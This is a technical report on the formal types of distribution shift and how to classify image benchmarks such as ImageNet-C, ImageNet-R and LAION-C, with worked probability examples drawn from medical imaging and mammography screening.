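# Which distribution shifts image benchmarks test: covariate, label, concept and subpopulation shift from ImageNet-C to WILDS

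## The formal types of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of images and labels in a classifier's training data and the one it meets in testing or use. It can arise when a hospital replaces its scanners or its patient population ages. Textbook machine learning assumes that the two distributions match, and accuracy on held-out images from the training source reliably predicts accuracy elsewhere only to the extent that they do. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes, because the remedy depends on it.

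*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography system alongside the human readers of two National Health Service screening services in London in 2023, without letting its output affect anyone's care. The system's threshold for recommending that a woman be recalled for further tests came from 2016 data. In the first two weeks or so, the system recommended recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. It still ranked cases as well as it had in an earlier retrospective study, with a 0.98 probability that a breast with cancer scored higher than one without, but the threshold no longer fitted the data. After the team adjusted the threshold, the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

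Much of the research on distribution shift in images starts from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its most used version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Researchers have long trained and compared classifiers on it, and benchmarks such as ImageNet-C and ObjectNet test those classifiers on images that differ from the training images.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine-learning systems, included robustness to distributional change among its problems. It said that a model should often perform well on the new distribution and should detect when it is performing badly. A classifier that doesn't detect its own poor performance may give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody checks it.

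### Two factorizations of one distribution

Write X for the image and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every pair of image and label, and probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X,Y) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

In the upper line, P(X) describes which images turn up and P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label for a given image. In the lower line, P(Y) gives the class proportions and P(X|Y) describes what the images of each class look like. Both lines are true of any joint distribution, and a modeller can use either one as long as the distribution stays the same. When it shifts, a change in one factor of one line will usually change both factors of the other.

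Storkey (2009), in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, argued for factorizing the joint distribution P(X, Y) to match how the data arose. If the image determines the label, P(X) can change without changing P(Y|X). If the label names a cause of the image's appearance, such as a disease, P(X|Y) is the stable part, and a change in P(Y) alters P(Y|X). Most classifiers learn P(Y|X) directly, so such a change leaves them out of date.

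Which case applies depends on where the labels came from. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) suggest asking whether someone could have changed the label by digitally editing the image before it was labelled. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion could change the label if a doctor marked the lesion "suspicious" by eye, but not if the label was a biopsy result. They acknowledge that the answer is sometimes unclear, for instance when the labels come from radiology reports whose writers had seen blood tests as well as the scan.

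### Covariate, label, class-conditional and concept shift

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) Suppose dermatologists label photographs of moles by eye, and a clinic that used to photograph mostly backs starts photographing mostly faces. The mix of images changes, but any given image would still receive the same label. The class proportions may well change too, since P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over the images that arrive, so a change in the share of suspicious moles doesn't prove that label shift has occurred.

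Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. When a screening programme for the general population starts to take referred patients, the proportion of images showing disease rises, but those images look the same as before. This proportion can vary widely between real sites. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD. These differences are not pure label shift, because the patients at Emory were also younger than Duke's and those in the iCAD data older. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* argues that sites differ in the prevalence of a disease's underlying causes. If different causes change the image in different ways, P(X|Y) will change along with P(Y).

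Class-conditional shift is a change in P(X|Y), meaning that the same class looks different. The standard example is replacing photographs of dogs with drawings. In medicine, Castro and colleagues distinguish manifestation shift, where the disease takes another physical form in the new patients, from acquisition shift, where a scanner or protocol records the same anatomy differently.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) caused by a change in the rule or relation linking an image to its label. If a professional body lowers the size at which a lung nodule counts as suspicious, radiologists may label the same scan benign one year and suspicious the next. Concept drift is concept shift that happens over time. Performative shift is a change in the data caused by deploying the model or acting on its predictions. It is defined by its cause and can affect any of the factors above.

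### A change in prevalence is not a change of concept

The definition of concept shift contains the word "because", and a small calculation shows why it has to. Suppose that a visible sign appears in 80% of images of diseased patients and in 10% of images of healthy ones. At a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, 1,000 images include 100 diseased and 900 healthy ones. The sign appears in 80 of the diseased images and 90 of the healthy ones, so an image with the sign is diseased with probability 80/170, or 0.47. At a clinic where 40% have the disease, the counts are 320 and 60, and the probability is 320/380, or 0.84. For a prevalence π, Bayes' rule gives

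P(diseased | sign) = 0.8π / (0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)).

For images without the sign, the probability of disease rises from 0.02 to 0.13. So P(Y|X) has changed for every image, even though the labelling rule and the appearance of the disease are the same as before.

A classifier that learned its probabilities at the low-prevalence clinic and calls an image diseased only above 0.5 will call every image healthy. That is right 90% of the time at that clinic but only 60% of the time at the other, where calling an image diseased whenever the sign is present would be right 86% of the time. The classifier can be corrected without retraining. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 9 at the first clinic and 2 to 3 at the second, six times as high, so multiplying the classifier's odds by six raises the probability of disease given the sign from 0.47 to 0.84. This works when the new prevalence is known; estimating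 it from unlabelled images is a separate problem.

A concept shift can produce the same two probabilities. The low-prevalence clinic keeps its patients and images, but a new guideline widens the definition of the disease until 84% of images with the sign and 13% of those without it count as diseased. P(Y|X) alone can't distinguish this from the change in prevalence, but the rest of the distribution can. Under label shift, the share of images with the sign rises from 17% to 38%, and the sign still appears in 80% of diseased and 10% of healthy images. Under the new guideline, the share stays at 17% because the images are the same, and the sign now appears in about 57% of images labelled diseased and 4% of those labelled healthy. The new guideline also changes some patients' diagnoses, whereas under label shift each patient keeps the diagnosis they would have had before.

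The same arithmetic can test whether label shift explains the 11.3% recall rate in the London screening services. In the retrospective study by Kelly and colleagues, the system flagged 91.3% of the cancers that screening had found and 5.9% of the women without such a cancer. If those two rates had held and only the prevalence had changed, a recall rate of 11.3% would have required cancer in about 6% of the women. Screening found it in 0.79%. The calculation assumes that the first deployment threshold was about as strict as the retrospective one, but the gap is wide enough to rule out label shift as the main cause. Equipment is a more likely cause, though the study does not establish it. In the retrospective data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Equipment also mattered in *AI performance varies considerably across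 mammography devices*, where setting a separate threshold for each device cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

### Subpopulation shift

Subpopulation shift needs one more variable. Let G record the group to which an image belongs, such as a hospital, a camera or the sex of the patient. The joint distribution is then a mixture,

P(X,Y) = Σ P(G=g) P(X,Y | G=g), summed over the groups g,

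and subpopulation shift changes the proportions P(G) while the distribution inside each group stays the same. WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, uses this mixture notation. Storkey's name for the case in which nobody observes the groups is mixture component shift, and he treats it as an extension of label shift in which a hidden source takes the place of the class.

The definition refers only to G, so subpopulation shift can coincide with any of the other types, depending on what the groups are. It is label shift if the groups are the classes, and covariate shift if they are day and night photographs labelled by the same rule.

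Groups can also cut across classes. Suppose 95% of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and 5% on a beach, while the test set is split evenly. P(X|cow) has changed, so this is also a class-conditional shift. Spurious correlations usually do harm in this way. Grass and cows go together in training but may not elsewhere, so a classifier that relied on the grass will miss cows on the beach.

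Subpopulation shift can change even P(Y|X). Suppose a borderline scan is equally common at two hospitals, but readers call it diseased 90% of the time at hospital A and 30% of the time at hospital B. If each hospital supplies half of the pooled data, the probability that this scan is labeled "diseased" is 0.60. If B's share rises to 80%, the probability falls to 0.42, even though neither hospital has changed how it labels scans. Describing a benchmark as a test of subpopulation shift therefore doesn't specify which of the factors it changes.

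### One name, several meanings

Other papers use these terms in different senses. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collects the rival definitions. Most authors require P(Y|X) to stay fixed under covariate shift, but one paper it covers defines covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), and another gives two definitions that are not equivalent.

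| Term used here | What changes | What stays the same | Other names for it, or for part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which images turn up | The probability of each label given the image | Population drift |
| Label shift | The class proportions | The look of each class | Prior probability shift, prevalence shift, target shift |
| Class-conditional shift | The look of a class | No condition | Manifestation shift, acquisition shift, sometimes concept shift |
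| Concept shift | The rule or relation that links image to label | No condition | Concept drift, class definition change, annotation shift |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of the groups | The distribution inside each group | Mixture component shift |

Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed standard terms that depend on causal direction. They reserve covariate shift for problems in which the image determines the label, and prior probability shift, their name for label shift, for problems in which the label determines the image. (Their closing summary misprints the definition of prior probability shift, holding P(Y|X) fixed instead of P(X|Y), which their Definition 3 holds fixed.) Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) constant in the first kind of problem, or a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) constant in the second.

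Under that scheme, the move from photographs to drawings can count as concept shift, since a picture of a dog looks the way it does because of the dog. For image work, it is more useful to separate changes in appearance from changes in the labelling rule, because they need different fixes. A developer whose classifier fails on drawings can add labelled drawings and keep all the old photographs, but a change in the labelling rule makes some of the old labels wrong.

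Moreno-Torres and colleagues also mention cases in which both factors change at once, which they considered rarer than the others and impossible to solve at the time. It is doubtful that such cases are rarer for images, because the breast-mass study found all five types of shift that Castro and colleagues list relevant to its three datasets.

In this report, a "domain" is a recorded source or condition of the data, such as a hospital, a camera or a year. Storkey uses "domain shift" more narrowly, for a change in how something is measured while the thing itself stays the same, as when a camera moves from a well-lit place to a dark one.

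### Support, and the limits of reweighting

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with non-zero probability under it. Support matters because the standard correction for covariate shift reuses the training data, so it can only work with the kinds of images those data contain.

That correction gives each training image the weight

w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x),

so that images which are commoner in the test distribution count for more. If P(Y|X) is the same on both sides, the weighted average loss on training data equals, in expectation, the ordinary average loss on test data. Suppose that 90% of the training images show daylight scenes and 10% night scenes, that the test set has equal numbers of each, and that a classifier errs on 5% of the former and 30% of the latter. Its error rate on the training distribution is 7.5%. The weights are 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for daylight and 0.5/0.1,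 or 5, for night, and the weighted error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 17.5%, which is the error rate on the test distribution. The developer obtains it without a single test label.

With no night images in training, the weight for night is 0.5 divided by zero, so no weighting of daylight scenes can show how well the classifier works in the dark. Reweighting also works poorly when night images are present but rare, because a few heavily weighted images dominate the average. With 10% night images, 10,000 weighted training images give an estimate about as precise as roughly 3,600 images from the test distribution would, and with 1% they are equivalent to only about 400. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that the variance of such estimates is very large or even infinite unless the two distributions are close together.

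Reweighting requires every kind of image in the test distribution to have some probability in training. The reverse is not required, because training images of kinds that never appear in testing get weight zero. Moreno-Torres and colleagues state a "support condition" in the opposite direction because they are asking whether the training set could have arisen by selection from the test population. They also note that reweighting fails when the selection gave some inputs no chance of entering the training set.

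Weighting can also be used to train a model, as in Shimodaira's (2000) *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. He showed that, with enough data, this density ratio is the best weight when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true P(Y|X). If some setting does match, ordinary unweighted training is best. Storkey emphasizes that a model that is right everywhere doesn't need weighting. He sees weighting as a way to reduce computation, because it lets a model that is too simple for the whole range of inputs, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, fit well in the region where the test data lie.

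Researchers can seldom judge support from the pixels of photographs, because two collections hardly ever share an identical image. They use recorded variables instead. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* uses grades of image quality. Its source data held images of adequate, good and excellent quality. A target set of only adequate images is a subpopulation shift within the support, and reweighting could in principle handle it. A target set of images of insufficient quality, a grade absent from the source, lies outside the support. Testing on domains absent from training, such as a new hospital, is called domain generalization, and there too the training data may contain nothing to reweight.

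Covariate shift is hard to verify for images outside the support of the training distribution. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, class most robustness datasets for ImageNet models as covariate shift because the images come from another source while the labels keep their meaning. That is reasonable as a claim about the labelling rule, but the training data cannot confirm it for kinds of images they don't contain, since they have no labels for them.

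*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* goes further and calls the covariate shift assumption untestable. This is true while the new images have no labels, because P(Y|X) can't be observed and a failure of the assumption can go unnoticed. Assumptions such as label shift are typically easier to test because they restrict the distribution of the images. In the prevalence example, the sign must appear in between 10% and 80% of images, whatever the mix of diseased and healthy patients. If it appears in only 5% of a large new batch, the developer can tell without labelling any images that something other than the prevalence has changed.

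## How to decide which type of shift a benchmark tests

A benchmark comes with labels for its test images, so a user might expect to find its type of shift by comparing P(Y|X) in the training and test sets. That works only for kinds of images that occur in both. For all other kinds, the user has to find out how the builders made the dataset. Castro and colleagues likewise begin their advice for medical imaging studies with gathering information on how people collected and annotated the data. Six questions, taken in order, are enough to classify most image benchmarks:

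1. What is the training distribution?
2. Who or what produced the label, and from what evidence?
3. Did the builders hold the class counts fixed?
4. Do the training and test images overlap in support?
5. Which groups changed in proportion?
6. Did the annotation rule stay the same?

The source of the label matters most, because it largely determines whether P(Y|X) can change.

### The training distribution and the choice of test images

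The type of shift a benchmark tests depends on the training set as well as the test set. A test set of drawings lies outside the support of a training set of photographs, but it may be only a subpopulation shift if the training set included a few drawings. Pre-training makes the type harder to determine because it adds to the images a model has learned from. Djolonga and colleagues, for example, tested classifiers that were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 13 million images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. These classifiers had seen many images that aren't in ImageNet's own training set. Many developers don't publish the training data of their current models, so users of those models can determine what shift a benchmark tests relative to ImageNet, but not relative to the data the model was trained on.

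Benchmark builders can also create a shift by choosing which images to keep. Castro and colleagues sort these choices by whether they depend on the image, the label or both. Rejecting noisy scans has an effect like changing the scanner, while choosing patients by diagnosis changes the prevalence of the disease in the dataset. A choice that depends on both the image and the label can create an association between them that doesn't exist in the population.

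ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that ResNet classifiers (a standard family of neural networks) got wrong, and selecting photographs this way can change P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the image. Suppose annotators label a certain kind of ambiguous photograph "wolf" 90% of the time and "husky" 10% of the time, and the classifier always answers "wolf". If the builders keep only the classifier's errors, every remaining photograph of this kind has the label "husky". The probability of "wolf" given the image falls from 0.9 to 0, although the annotators did nothing differently. For photographs whose label is beyond doubt, the selection changes which images appear but not P(Y|X). Djolonga and colleagues describe ImageNet-A as having a strong selection bias in addition to its covariate shift.

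### Where the label came from

When annotators label images by looking at them, P(Y|X) describes how they label a given image. It stays nearly the same for any mix of images, as long as comparable annotators follow the same instructions. Djolonga and colleagues could therefore class most ImageNet robustness sets as covariate shifts, though they doubted that ObjectNet is one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues similarly argue in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023) that P(Y|X) is less likely to change in vision, because people label an image by looking at it and the pixels often contain most of the information needed to predict the label. They make an exception for severe labelling noise. In tabular data, by contrast, an unrecorded variable such as lifestyle can differ between two regions, so that people with identical records have different risks of disease. Their claim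 about images is a conjecture, since all the datasets they measured were tabular.

Either of the two reasons they give can hold without the other. An annotator who labels a blurry photograph by eye may be unsure, but a similar annotator would be just as unsure about the same photograph in another dataset. A biopsy result, by contrast, doesn't come from the image, but P(Y|X) will still be stable if the disease is unmistakable in the scan. If the probability of disease given a scan is 0.999, raising the prior odds sixfold, as in the earlier comparison of two clinics, increases it only to 0.9998. The same change raised the probability for an ambiguous scan from 0.47 to 0.84.

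P(Y|X) is most likely to change when the label comes from a source other than the image and the image leaves it uncertain. For example, the wealth label for a satellite image of a village may come from a household survey, and villages with similar roofs can differ in wealth between two countries. In a microscopy experiment, the label may be the treatment a technician applied to the cells. If the treatment barely changed how the cells look, the probability of each treatment given the image depends on how often the technician used it.

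Even mild labelling noise can cause a shift, but only if it differs between the two datasets. Suppose each dermatologist, judging independently, has an 80% chance of calling a certain kind of borderline mole suspicious. Such moles will be labelled suspicious 80% of the time in a dataset with one reader per image, but 94% of the time in a dataset based on the majority vote of five readers. P(Y|X) differs between the datasets even though every reader followed the same guideline. The method of combining annotators' answers is therefore best treated as part of the annotation rule.

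### The case for a class-conditional shift

The opposing interpretation starts from how images are produced. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal prediction, where a model predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal prediction, where it predicts a cause from its effect. The paper's example of anticausal prediction is recognizing handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, and this intention causes the hand movement that produces the image, so the class Y causes the image X.

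P(X|Y) is then the mechanism that turns a class into an image, and P(Y) is how often each class occurs. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the two are independent, meaning that a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. Because P(Y|X) depends on both, they recommend modelling P(X|Y) first and deriving P(Y|X) from it with Bayes' rule. On this account, a country where people put a bar through their sevens differs in P(X|Y) from countries where they don't. Drawings also differ from photographs in P(X|Y), because the same class, such as dog, produces different images in each.

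*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on learning from several environments, ends with a dialogue in which a fictional student disputes this. He argues that most image classification is causal, because the classifier learns to predict human annotations from pixels, and annotators choose their labels after seeing the image. Dataset builders often use several annotators to make the label close to deterministic. If the labeling process is close to deterministic and the same in every environment, P(Y|X) won't vary between them. Another student points out that this doesn't cover labels such as the biopsy result that accompanies an X-ray.

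Much of this disagreement is about what Y refers to. Suppose a stroke could be a 1 or a 7, and people in one country write their ones with a long upstroke. If Y is the digit the writer intended, P(Y|X) has changed, because people there who write that stroke more often mean a 1. But if Y is the annotators' answer, P(Y|X) is the same when the annotators don't know the local handwriting and still read the stroke as a 7. A benchmark's documentation usually shows which kind of label it contains, and therefore which interpretation applies.

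A third view, from *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), is that hidden factors, such as what the object is, cause both the image and the label, and neither causes the other. The anticausal reading is a good approximation if the labels capture the hidden factors with little error, and the causal reading is a good approximation if the images do. A clear photograph of a common object with a careful label meets both conditions, which helps explain why people can hold either reading of ImageNet without obvious contradiction.

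The same paper objects to the causal reading on the grounds that learned classifiers are often unstable across domains and easy to fool. That doesn't refute the reading, because a classifier can fail while P(Y|X) stays exactly the same. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that, with finite data, training may favour a simple function that fits well where training images are common but badly where test images are common.

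They also derived a prediction about semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on both labelled and unlabelled examples. If the image causes the label, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so extra unlabelled images should not help estimate it. If the label causes the image, they may help, for instance because images of one class form a cluster. An analysis of results from three earlier studies supported the prediction. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* cites the many successes of semi-supervised image classification as evidence that images are effects of their labels.

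An improvement from unlabelled data is weak evidence for classifying a benchmark. Castro and colleagues note that unlabelled data can stabilise an imperfect model even when the image causes the label. When people sort photographs into dogs and cats by eye, the image causes the label, but the labels will also match the clusters in the images, so unlabelled photographs could still help.

### What labelled data can settle

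Class counts settle more than they seem to. The distribution of images is an average over the classes,

P(X) = Σ P(Y=y) P(X | Y=y), summed over the classes y.

If the class proportions are the same in training and testing but P(X) differs, then P(X|Y=y) must differ for at least one class. A benchmark that keeps the class proportions but changes the distribution of images therefore tests a class-conditional shift, whatever caused its labels.

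A change in how each class looks can also be a covariate shift. If a benchmark replaces 500 photographs of dogs and 500 of cats with the same numbers of drawings, a recognizable drawing of a dog still has the label "dog" with probability 1. The two descriptions conflict only for ambiguous images. If some drawings could show either animal, and the artist's intention supplies the label, P(Y|X) for those drawings depends on how many dogs and cats the artist drew.

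Builders create a label shift, intentionally or not, when a benchmark's class proportions differ from those in the training data. This happens when they give every class the same number of test images although some classes were more common in training. It also happens when a benchmark covers only some of the training classes, because the omitted classes' proportions fall to zero. An evaluator can largely remove this second effect by limiting the classifier's answers to the covered classes and comparing its score with its score on ordinary test images of those classes.

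Labels are less help in distinguishing covariate shift from concept shift when the training and test supports don't overlap. If a training set contains no drawings, P(Y | drawing) in training is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that a conditional probability can take any value on inputs that have zero probability without changing the rest of the distribution. The shift is therefore a covariate shift if P(Y | drawing) in training is set to match the test labels, and a concept shift if it is set to anything else. Both choices fit the training data. Liu and colleagues accordingly compare P(Y|X) only where the two distributions share support.

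The gap also affects theoretical guarantees. A standard bound on test error includes a term for how much the training and test labelling functions disagree. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the training function is not unique for images outside the training support, so the disagreement on those images has no definite value.

P(X|Y) can be compared even when the two datasets' inputs have disjoint supports. Dogs occur in both datasets, so P(X|dog) is defined in both, and a sample of labelled images can show that it has changed, which is a class-conditional shift. The sample can't show that P(Y|X) stayed the same, or which variable causes the other. Schölkopf and colleagues say that causal direction can't be inferred from two variables without further assumptions, such as additive noise.

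Measuring how far two supports overlap is also hard. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) define the intensity of a shift as the share of the test support that lies outside the training support. They assume that P(Y|X) is constant, and their definition excludes completely disjoint supports. Since the exact share is typically impossible to calculate for images, they use the average distance from each test image to its nearest training image. This average is easiest to interpret when compared with the same average for held-out images from the training source. It also depends on how distance is measured. For example, two photographs of the same scene taken at different exposures can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel.

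### Groups and the annotation rule

To check for subpopulation shift, a user needs to know which group each image belongs to. If every test group also occurs in training, the user can compare the groups' proportions in the two sets, then check whether the images within each group have changed. In the earlier example of daylight and night scenes, the change in proportions alone would produce an error rate of 17.5%. An observed rate of 25% on a large test set would mean that something within the groups had also changed. If a test group doesn't occur in training, the benchmark tests domain generalization.

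To compare the annotation rules, a user can start with the class definitions, the instructions, the annotators' training and the way the builders combined the annotators' answers. Relabelling can reveal differences that the documents may miss. If annotators label a sample of the test images under the training set's rules, their answers supply the values of P(Y|X) that the training data lack. Systematic disagreement with the benchmark's labels indicates a concept shift. This works for drawings as well as photographs, because annotators apply the training rules directly to each image and the user doesn't have to infer the label from the training data. It doesn't work when labels come from biopsies or surveys, where the equivalent is to collect new results in both the training and test locations.

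### What each reading commits a user to

Classifying a benchmark of drawings as a covariate shift assumes that the same labelling rule applies to photographs and drawings, so a single classifier could in principle label both correctly. A classifier trained on photographs may still fail on drawings. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a case in which the covariate shift assumption holds and the two input distributions are close, yet the best classifier for the training distribution fails completely on the test distribution.

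If the user treats P(X|Y) as the factor that changed, P(Y|X) may have changed too, and it will need correcting whenever the class proportions change. Unlabelled drawings may then contain information about the labels. The user also needs to assume something about how the look of each class changed, because otherwise the photographs don't constrain what a drawing of a dog looks like. Concept shift is harder still, and Liu and colleagues warn that when P(Y|X) changes, a model may have to do worse on one distribution to do well on another.

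### Five types of shift in medical images

Castro and colleagues built the source of the label into a classification for medical imaging. They add a variable Z for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image X records imperfectly. If annotators read the label off the image, the joint distribution of the three variables is

P(Z) P(X|Z) P(Y|X),

and if the label names a cause of the anatomy, such as a disease, it is

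P(Y) P(Z|Y) P(X|Z).

Each of their five shifts changes one of these factors. They match the shifts only roughly to general machine learning terms, and the match for acquisition shift depends on the label.

| Shift | Factor that changes | Examples | Formal type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | P(Z), with labels read off the image | Ages, diets, genetics | Covariate shift; also subpopulation shift if only the proportions of recorded groups change |
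| Annotation | P(Y given X), with labels read off the image | Grading policy, annotators' experience | Concept shift |
| Prevalence | P(Y), with the label as a cause | Balance of cases and controls | Label shift |
| Manifestation | P(Z given Y), with the label as a cause | A disease takes another physical form | Class-conditional shift |
| Acquisition | P(X given Z), with either kind of label | Scanner, resolution, protocol | Covariate shift if labels are read off the image, otherwise class-conditional shift |

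Population shift is the mildest of the five in theory. A predictor that is correct for one population remains correct for the other, as long as the training data cover the new patients. Annotation shift may require experts to relabel part of the data, and correcting manifestation shift requires strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance changed.

The scheme is harder to apply when the labels are biopsy results and the new patients are older. Their anatomy differs, which changes P(Z|Y), but the disease may look the same. *RadEdit* (2023), which tests biomedical vision models on edited images, uses "manifestation shift" only for changes in how the target appears and "population shift" for other differences in anatomy. Formally, both are class-conditional shifts.

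Other authors classify more shifts as covariate shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences in scanners, protocols and patient populations as common causes of covariate shift. That is correct for labels that radiologists read off the image, but it can be wrong for biopsy labels. In the earlier low-prevalence clinic, the probability of disease given the sign is 0.47. Suppose a new scanner shows the sign in 60% of diseased patients instead of 80% and, because of artefacts, in 20% of healthy ones instead of 10%. The prevalence is unchanged, but the probability of disease given the sign falls to 0.06/0.24, or 0.25. If the label were instead a radiologist's note that the sign was visible, its probability given the sign would be 1 on both scanners.

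A developer who sees only the unlabelled images could easily choose the wrong correction. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a change in image characteristics can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence. Here the share of images with the sign rises from 17% to 24%. If the developer assumes label shift, solving 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.24 gives a prevalence π of 20%, and the corrected probability of disease given the sign is 0.16/0.24, or 0.67. If the developer assumes covariate shift, the probability stays at 0.47. Both are well above the true value of 0.25, and correcting for label shift makes the error larger.

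## ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R: the same classes with a changed appearance

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R test ImageNet classifiers on familiar classes whose appearance has changed. ImageNet-C contains digitally corrupted photographs, and ImageNet-R contains images of drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions. Djolonga and colleagues describe most ImageNet robustness sets as covariate shifts, and the term fits most of the images in these two. It is doubtful for the heaviest corruptions, and it means little for a model trained on web images that already included cartoons and blurry photographs.

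### How ImageNet-C is built and scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 labelled photographs that researchers normally use for testing. The corruptions belong to four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
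- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, which gives 75 distorted versions of every photograph and 3.75 million images in all. Software generates them with some random variation, so the fog differs from one foggy image to the next. Researchers may train classifiers on ImageNet and other data, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because networks trained on one kind of blur often fail on another. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter.

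Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score for each one is relative to AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s,c) is a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s,c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s,c), with both sums over the five severities.

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. For ResNet-50, the values in the order listed above are 80, 82, 83, 75, 89, 78, 80, 78, 75, 66, 57, 71, 85, 77 and 77, which average 76.9%. Hendrycks and Dietterich report 76.7%, presumably because they averaged before rounding.

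A low mCE can simply reflect a low error rate on clean images. Suppose AlexNet errs on 80% of the images with some corruption and ResNet-50 on 62%, which gives ResNet-50 a corruption error of 78%. On clean images their error rates are 43.5% and 23.9%, so the corruption added 36.5 percentage points to AlexNet's error and 38.1 to ResNet-50's. The ratio of these increases is 104%. The relative mCE averages such ratios, and ResNet-50's was 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had become more accurate between AlexNet and ResNet but hardly any more robust.

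Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) mentions that researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in a different codebase for *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) and got an mCE of 80.6%, which is 3.9 points worse than the original figure for the same architecture. That gap is larger than the 3.3 points by which DenseNet-121, a newer design, had beaten ResNet-50 in 2019.

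The mCE also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, so frosted glass counts as much as JPEG compression. A user who knows how often each corruption occurs in deployment can weight the raw error rates by those frequencies, if the simulated corruptions resemble the real ones.

### When a corruption hides the object

Each of the 75 corrupted versions contains every validation photograph once, with its original label. The class proportions therefore match the clean set's, so label shift cannot explain any of the difference between a classifier's clean and corrupted scores. ImageNet-C is a class-conditional shift because the images change while the class proportions stay the same. It is also a covariate shift if P(Y|X) stayed the same.

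For a slightly blurred dog it did, because anyone who looks at the picture will still call it a dog. But nobody labelled the corrupted images. Each one inherits the label of the clean photograph, so if X′ is the corrupted version of X,

P(Y | X′ = x′) = Σ P(Y | X = x) P(X = x | X′ = x′), summed over the clean images x.

The label probabilities for a corrupted image are an average over all the clean images that could have produced it. Under mild corruption, there is only one such image, or several that show the same thing, but severe corruption may make photographs of different classes indistinguishable.

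Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of husky and wolf photographs, and heavy blur turns them all into the same grey smear. The benchmark then labels the smear "husky" half the time. Annotators labelling naturally blurred photographs by eye might call the same smear a husky nine times in ten, because they see more huskies than wolves. A classifier that learned from those annotators and always answers "husky" would agree with them 90% of the time but be right on only 50% of such images in the benchmark. For these images, P(Y|X) differs between the annotators' labels and the benchmark's, so the shift is not covariate shift.

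The inherited label may still be the right one for the user, since a driver needs to know about a pedestrian hidden by fog. But the label comes from evidence outside the image, as a biopsy result does. Using it also limits the best possible score. If a corruption at its highest severity completely hides the class in a fifth of the images, a classifier can only guess on those images, and its average error over the five severities cannot fall much below 4%.

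How many images this affects depends on how well people can still recognize the objects. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". They cite experiments by Dodge and Karam in which people outperformed the networks of the time on noisy and blurred images, even after the networks had trained on such images. Those experiments don't show at which severity people stop recognizing the class.

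Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) measured human accuracy on *LAION-C*, a newer benchmark with harsher distortions. It applies six distortions at five intensities to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Nineteen participants gave 11,400 answers in all. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to pick a class. With 16 classes, guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the best human scores in the table below come from several people.

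The table also gives the best score among the models Li and colleagues list, and the score of a large vision transformer after they trained it on more than 336,000 images with these distortions.

| Distortion | Best person | Best listed model | Model trained on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 58.0% | 53.6% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 58.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitches | 78.7% | 78.2% | 96.8% |
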